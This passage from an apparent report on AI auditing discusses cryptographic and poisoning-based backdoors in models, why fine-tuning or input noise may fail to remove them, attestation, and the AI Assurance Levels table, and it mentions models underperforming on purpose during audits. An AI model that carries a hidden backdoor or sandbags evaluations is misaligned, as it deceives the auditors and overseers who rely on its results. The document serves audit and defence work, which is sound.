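The white-box theorems do not cover large language models, which have many layers, all adjusted in training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open how far it extends. The black-box idea is easier to apply to large language models, because a provider could attach a signature check to almost any model. The basic construction does not hide the check, so an evaluator with access to the weights might find it. This is a good reason to want more than question-and-answer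 access. The theorems show what a provider could do, but are not evidence that any provider has done it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a weaker attacker, who can only plant labelled examples with and without the trigger in the training data, cannot hide a backdoor this well. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise new triggers, a defender can learn to recognise them in the same way. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the trigger rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

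Kaneko's result is reassuring about an outsider who slips bad examples into a provider's training data. It does not cover a dishonest provider, which can write a backdoor directly into the weights or choose the random numbers. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which an evaluator will rarely have before someone uses it.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider three remedies that do not depend on finding the backdoor, and all have limits. The customer could supply the random numbers and demand a proof of the rest of the training, but this is much harder when the provider also designs the training method. The customer could train the model a little further to try to damage the backdoor, but a provider can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that the usual form of further training leaves it unchanged. The customer could also add random noise to every input to blur the trigger,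 but this works only if the noise is larger than the trigger, and too much noise ruins the model's ordinary answers.

### A narrow guarantee and its broad reading

Attestation is still useful, because the statistics are worthless if the provider has swapped the model or read the questions. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model on Chatbot Arena was the version the provider offered to the public. Arena now asks for written confirmation when a provider offers early access to a model there, but a matching hash would be better evidence. OpenMined argues that uncertainty about leaked tests has damaged confidence in AI evaluations as a whole. *Attestable Audits* points out that recorded hashes also catch honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version of a model or mixing up two sets of results.

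People may mistake a narrow guarantee for a broad one. *Attestable Audits* itself cites research showing that audits can enable "fairwashing", in which an audit makes an unfair system look fair. Isaac and colleagues compare a contaminated test to an exam whose questions a student has already seen. The comparison also illustrates the limit of secure testing, because supervision can prevent cheating but can't ensure that an exam covers the right subjects.

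Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the whole. Besides configuration drift, they describe three forms that could affect the imagined result. The provider may have other, untested models, such as internal versions with fewer safeguards. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when an agent program links many of its answers together. A company may protect its public service well but store the model's weights so poorly that thieves can take them and run the model without the safeguards.

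Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, belongs to AVERI, one of the two evaluators in the Gemini pilot, so these warnings do not come from opponents of secure testing. The wording of a result can prevent some of the confusion. Attestation and a register can support the claim that "in one registered run, this version gave no answer graded harmful to 500 prompts in these five areas", but not the claim that the model was "independently verified as safe".

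### What further evidence auditors would want

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Audits at higher levels require more access and time, and rely less on the company's own statements.

| Level | Main evidence | What it can still miss | Estimated readiness, as of January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of tests through an API, on several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting to reveal; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already possible | $300,000–600,000 |
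| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with some access to the model's internals, test logs and staff; repeats of the company's own tests | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models and the right to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
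| AAL-4, very high | Hardware attestation, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

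A single attested score would not meet even AAL-1, although hardware attestation appears in the table only at the highest level. The score covers one version of the model in one configuration, and producing it involves no interviews or review of internal documents. The levels measure how much of a company the auditors have examined, while attestation makes one piece of evidence harder to fake, so auditors can use it at any level. At AAL-2, for instance, they have to confirm that the company has deployed the model they examined. The paper suggests comparing statistical patterns in the models' behaviour, but attested hashes would be more direct if the company also served the model from an enclave.

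The higher levels also close several gaps in the imagined result. AAL-2 auditors look for cherry-picked test results and for models that underperform on purpose, and they interview the people who make release decisions. At AAL-3, they monitor the deployed system for changes that would invalidate the score. To catch hidden runs, Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for all of a company's computing power, sampling its logs at random and paying whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions.

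Backdoors remain hard to find at every level. For the simple networks in the white-box theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues, full access to the weights and training data would not be enough to find one. AAL-3 also includes records of the training process, with cryptographic evidence of how the company produced the model. Auditors who distrust the provider would need those records to also cover the source of the random numbers used in training.
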